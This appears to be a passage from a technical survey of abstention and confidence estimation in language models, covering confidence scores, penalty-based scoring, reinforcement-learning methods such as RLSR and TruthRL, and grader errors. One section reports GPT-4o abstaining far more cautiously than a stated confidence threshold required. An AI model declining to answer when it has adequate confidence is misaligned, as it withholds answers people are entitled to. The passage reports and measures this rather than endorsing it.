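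A paper that compares classifiers with the 0/1 loss can cover most of these needs by reporting accuracy, AUROC and AURC. Readers can calculate AUGRC from the first two, and the lowest possible AURC from accuracy alone. The paper has to report AURC separately because accuracy and AUROC do not determine it, as the two orderings of the ten predictions show. Readers still need the risk-coverage curve to see at which coverages one classifier is better than another.

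## 2022 to 2026: Abstention in language models

Most models in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of labels. Language models write free text, which makes both confidence and correctness harder to measure. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same answer can take many forms. Asked who proposed general relativity, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "Einstein", 0.3 to "Albert Einstein", 0.1 to "A. Einstein" and 0.1 to "Hilbert". If it prints "Einstein", that text has a probability of 0.5, although the three forms with the same meaning have a total probability of 0.9. A correct answer may also be worded differently from the reference answer, so researchers often use another language model, the grader, to compare the two, and the grader also makes mistakes.

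### Confidence scores for free text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare four confidence functions. The simplest is the mean log-probability of the L tokens in the final answer:

κ = (1/L) Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

Dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a joint probability of 0.66, lower than a one-token answer at 0.7, but its mean log-probability is higher (−0.11 compared with −0.36).

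Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. A new prompt shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is true. The score is

κ = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, the score is 0.80.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, is also the basis of Dong and Shinnou's score. It deals directly with the problem of many wordings. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a program groups ten sampled answers by meaning, putting two in the same group only if each implies the other. If a share p_c of the answers falls in group c, the score is

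κ = Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and a split of seven, two and one scores −0.80. The score applies to the question rather than to the model's main answer, so it is still −0.80 if only one sample agrees with that answer. Another method uses the share of samples that agree with the main answer, here 0.1. Both methods produce many ties, since ten samples allow at most 42 different entropies.

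The fourth score comes from a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the model's internal activations at the end of the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The probe adds little computation but needs training on graded answers.

Many studies instead use stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the prompt asks the model to write after its answer. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with two other scores. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

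| Confidence function | Answers generated per question | AURC, HotPotQA | AURC, six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mean log-probability | 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among answers | 8 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The model nearly always stated a confidence close to 1, and its ECE on HotPotQA was 0.56, so its accuracy was about 0.43. Ranking answers at random would therefore give an AURC of about 0.57, and ranking them by stated confidence was barely better.

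Zhang and colleagues' results also favour sampling. They compared scores on three models and three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers with each score. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using mean log-probability were wrong, compared with 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy.

### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

If a test counts only right answers, abstaining can't raise a model's score, even if the model can identify its doubtful answers. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing on those 400 instead of abstaining raises its accuracy from 60% to 64% on average, but also produces about 360 false statements.

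*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The rule is Chow's, with costs of −1 for a right answer, 0 for a rejection and t/(1 − t) for an error. Ordinary accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so its target is zero and any guess is worth making. The paper lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The penalty for 0.75 should be 3, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 2/3.

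With a penalty of 1, the model in the example scores 600 points if it abstains and 280 if it guesses. Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same penalty to evaluate TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. They subtract the share of questions answered wrongly from the share answered correctly, so the break-even confidence is 0.5.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. With a penalty of 1, they score 0.049 and 0.64 per question. With a penalty of 9, they score 0.045 and zero. Neither result shows how accurate the second model would be if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, which requires comparing selective risk at the same coverage.

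### Whether models act on their confidence

Stating a target helps only if the model's decision to abstain depends on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 difficult factual questions. They rewrote the questions as four-option multiple choice, so confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling.

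OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered every question and was right on 63.7%. When it was then allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. Near the confidence level where GPT-4o switched from abstaining to answering, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

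GPT-4o did not use this information well, however. It was right on only 69.1% of the questions it still answered. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence. If that holds for these questions, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a simple threshold at the same coverage would have given about 94% accuracy. The prompt may have contributed. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, so the model may have abstained for reasons other than low confidence.

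To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak, then calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference while the model processed 500 other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The abstention rate was 7.0% with the strongest addition and 66.5% with the strongest subtraction.

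They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shift includes the abstain option's own probability. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so lowering that probability makes it abstain less almost by definition. The extra abstentions also did little to improve accuracy on answered questions, which rose from 53.7% to 59.2% as coverage fell from 93% to 33.5%.

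In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold T, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but it was too cautious. According to the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At a threshold of 50%, it therefore needed a confidence of 82% to answer half of the time, and at 75% it needed 96%. Some caution was reasonable, since the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice and mentioned no cost. Gemma hardly reacted to the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. A confidence target in a test's instructions may therefore measure how a model reacts to the wording as well as how well it judges its answers.

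### Rewarding a good ranking

Training can also improve the confidence scores. Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to generate answers that receive higher rewards. Their method, RLSR, ranks a pool of 1,536 answers by stated confidence and gives each answer the weight that an error at that rank would have in AURC. The reward is this weight for a right answer and its negative for a wrong one. In a pool of four, the weights are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, from most to least confident.

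The positive reward for correct answers is necessary. If only errors count, a model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of −(1 − p) times the weight, so it does best to state the lowest confidence every time. If correct answers add the weight and errors subtract it, the expected reward is (2p − 1) times the weight. The model then does best to state high confidence when p is above one half and low confidence when it is below. This reward gives it no incentive to distinguish a p of 0.6 from a p of 0.9, although AURC also depends on that distinction.

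Luo and colleagues compared RLSR with two established rewards. RLVR gives 1 point for a right answer. RLCR also subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, so a model gets the highest expected reward by stating p itself. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 model after training on HotPotQA.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at coverage 0.1 | AURC, six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
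| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

RLCR gave the best calibration and RLSR the best AURC. To separate ranking from accuracy, the researchers looked at questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 when all three were right and 0.52 when all three were wrong, while RLCR's was 0.45 and 0.39.

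The size of the gain is less certain. RLSR's accuracy of 66.0% is an average over two test sets. On one, RLSR reached 76% and RLCR 48%, but based on only 50 answers. On the other, RLSR reached 56% and RLCR 59%. In five runs with some randomness in the models' answers, RLSR's advantage over RLCR in AURC was 0.03, down from 0.07 but still larger than the variation between runs.

A better confidence function also removes most of RLSR's advantage over RLVR. With agreement among eight answers as the confidence score, the RLVR model had an AURC of 0.37, better than RLSR's 0.44 with stated confidence. A version of RLSR trained with agreement reached 0.35. RLSR is therefore most useful when generating eight answers per question would take too much compute.

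Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA models on medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. RLSR met the target with 78.9% accuracy, but answered only about 38 test questions. RLCR missed it with 72.2% on about 18 answers, and would have met it with one fewer error among them. For RLSR's 8 errors in 38 answers, the binomial bound from the 2017 section gives an upper limit of 35% on the true error rate at 95% confidence, so the result doesn't guarantee 75% accuracy.

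### Better answers or better abstention

RLSR trains a score and leaves the threshold to the user, whereas TruthRL trains the model itself to write "I don't know". TruthRL's reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value r for abstaining, so answering should have a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

In practice, changing r, the reward for abstaining, gives little control over when a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues trained models with r set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, for which the break-even confidence is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They tested them on TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of factual questions. Qwen2.5's coverage on TriviaQA was 74%, 73% and 73%. Llama 3.1's coverage on PopQA rose from 38% to 46%, even though the reward for abstaining had increased. In another experiment, a model with r = −1 answered almost everything,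 while one with r = −0.9 abstained often, even though answering should have a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence above 5%.

TruthRL still had lower selective risk than its starting model with a threshold on semantic entropy. To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues compared the two at equal coverage and counted how each removed errors. On TriviaQA, the starting Qwen2.5 model got about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong, and both methods abstained on 273:

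| Per 1,000 questions | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Errors removed by abstaining | 237 | 235 |
| Net errors removed by changing answers | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The two methods abstained about equally well by this count, and TruthRL's advantage came from changed answers. The pattern was similar on average across the three models and three question sets.

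The count can credit better answering for a gain that came from better abstention. Suppose training corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, leaving accuracy unchanged. If the model then answers the ten corrected questions and abstains on the ten spoiled ones, it has chosen perfectly when to abstain. But the count shows ten improved answers and ten bad abstentions, because the starting model had answered the spoiled questions correctly.

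Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with a direct test. They trained the same starting models only to answer correctly, then fitted a probe and put a threshold on its score. They compared this approach, TAPS, with TruthRL and two other methods that train models to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples marked as sure or unsure, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives average selective risk at the coverage of the method in each row.

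| Method | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on a model that hadn't been trained to abstain beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TAPS also beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three values of r, and its average advantage over all 27 was 1.5 percentage points. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where TAPS led by 5.1 points. TruthRL led by an average of 0.3 points on the other two models. The results show that training a model to abstain isn't necessary for similar results, but they don't show that TAPS is generally more accurate than TruthRL. TAPS also lets the user change coverage by moving the threshold.

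This agrees with what Feng and colleagues found for image classifiers trained to reject. Zhang and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

Training for accuracy can weaken a model's own confidence signals. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but for Llama it often lowered the AUROC of mean log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and score, so the gain in accuracy usually outweighed any loss in ranking.

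Training models to assess their own abilities can make them worse at answering questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), models decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Fine-tuning six models on the decision alone left them with an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics, while reinforcement learning preserved all of it. After training, Qwen3-4B's decisions had a macro-F1 (the average F1 for the two decisions) of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for decisions based on agreement among five sampled answers. The main benefit over sampling was reduced computation, since the trained model needed only about 151 tokens per decision and didn't have to finish an answer.

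### When the grader is wrong

All the results on free text depend on the grader. Zhang and colleagues checked their grader, gpt-oss-20b, against human labels on 300 outputs. It rejected 25 right answers and accepted one output that wasn't right. Gemini 3.6 Flash, by contrast, rejected one right answer and accepted 21 outputs that weren't right.

Such mistakes mix the two groups that AUROC compares. Let a be the share of truly right answers among those the grader accepts, and b the share among those it rejects. If its mistakes don't depend on the model's confidence, apart from whether the answer is right, then

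measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½) · (a − b)

Suppose a model gives 300 answers, of which 180 are right, and its true AUROC is 0.85. A grader that makes gpt-oss-20b's mistakes accepts 156 answers, of which 155 are right, and rejects 144, of which 25 are right. So a is 0.994, b is 0.174 and the measured AUROC is 0.79. The table shows how the measured AUROC depends on the grader's mistakes and the model's accuracy.

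| Right answers out of 300 | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 25 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 180 | 1 | 21 | 0.81 |
| 270 | 25 | 1 | 0.69 |

The more accurate model appears to rank its answers much worse, although the true AUROC is 0.85 in every row. It makes only 30 errors, so the 25 correct answers that the grader marks wrong make up almost half of its apparent errors.

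Grading mistakes that depend on confidence can also raise the measured AUROC. For the ten predictions in the first section, the true AUROC is 0.762 and the true AURC is 0.153. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model and marks the confident error at rank 4 as correct, AUROC rises to 0.938 and AURC falls to 0.044. If it marks the correct answer at rank 1 as wrong, perhaps because of unusual wording, AUROC falls to 0.542 and AURC rises to 0.446.

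Lenient graders also weaken penalty scoring. Kalai and colleagues note that a grader may count a wrong bluff as correct. If a grader accepts a tenth of wrong answers and the penalty is 1, answering becomes worthwhile at a confidence of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

Luo and colleagues graded four of their test sets with three different models. RLSR had the lowest AURC each time, but its lead over RLCR was 0.04 with Llama-3.1-8B as the grader and only 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the grader rejected 25 right answers in 300 outputs, which inflates the measured risk by roughly 8 percentage points, several times the average gap between TAPS and TruthRL. The comparison is still fair if the grader wrongly rejects answers equally often for both methods. It rejected 9 right answers among 100 outputs from the accuracy-trained models and 8 among 100 from TruthRL, but these samples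 are too small to rule out a difference as large as the gap.
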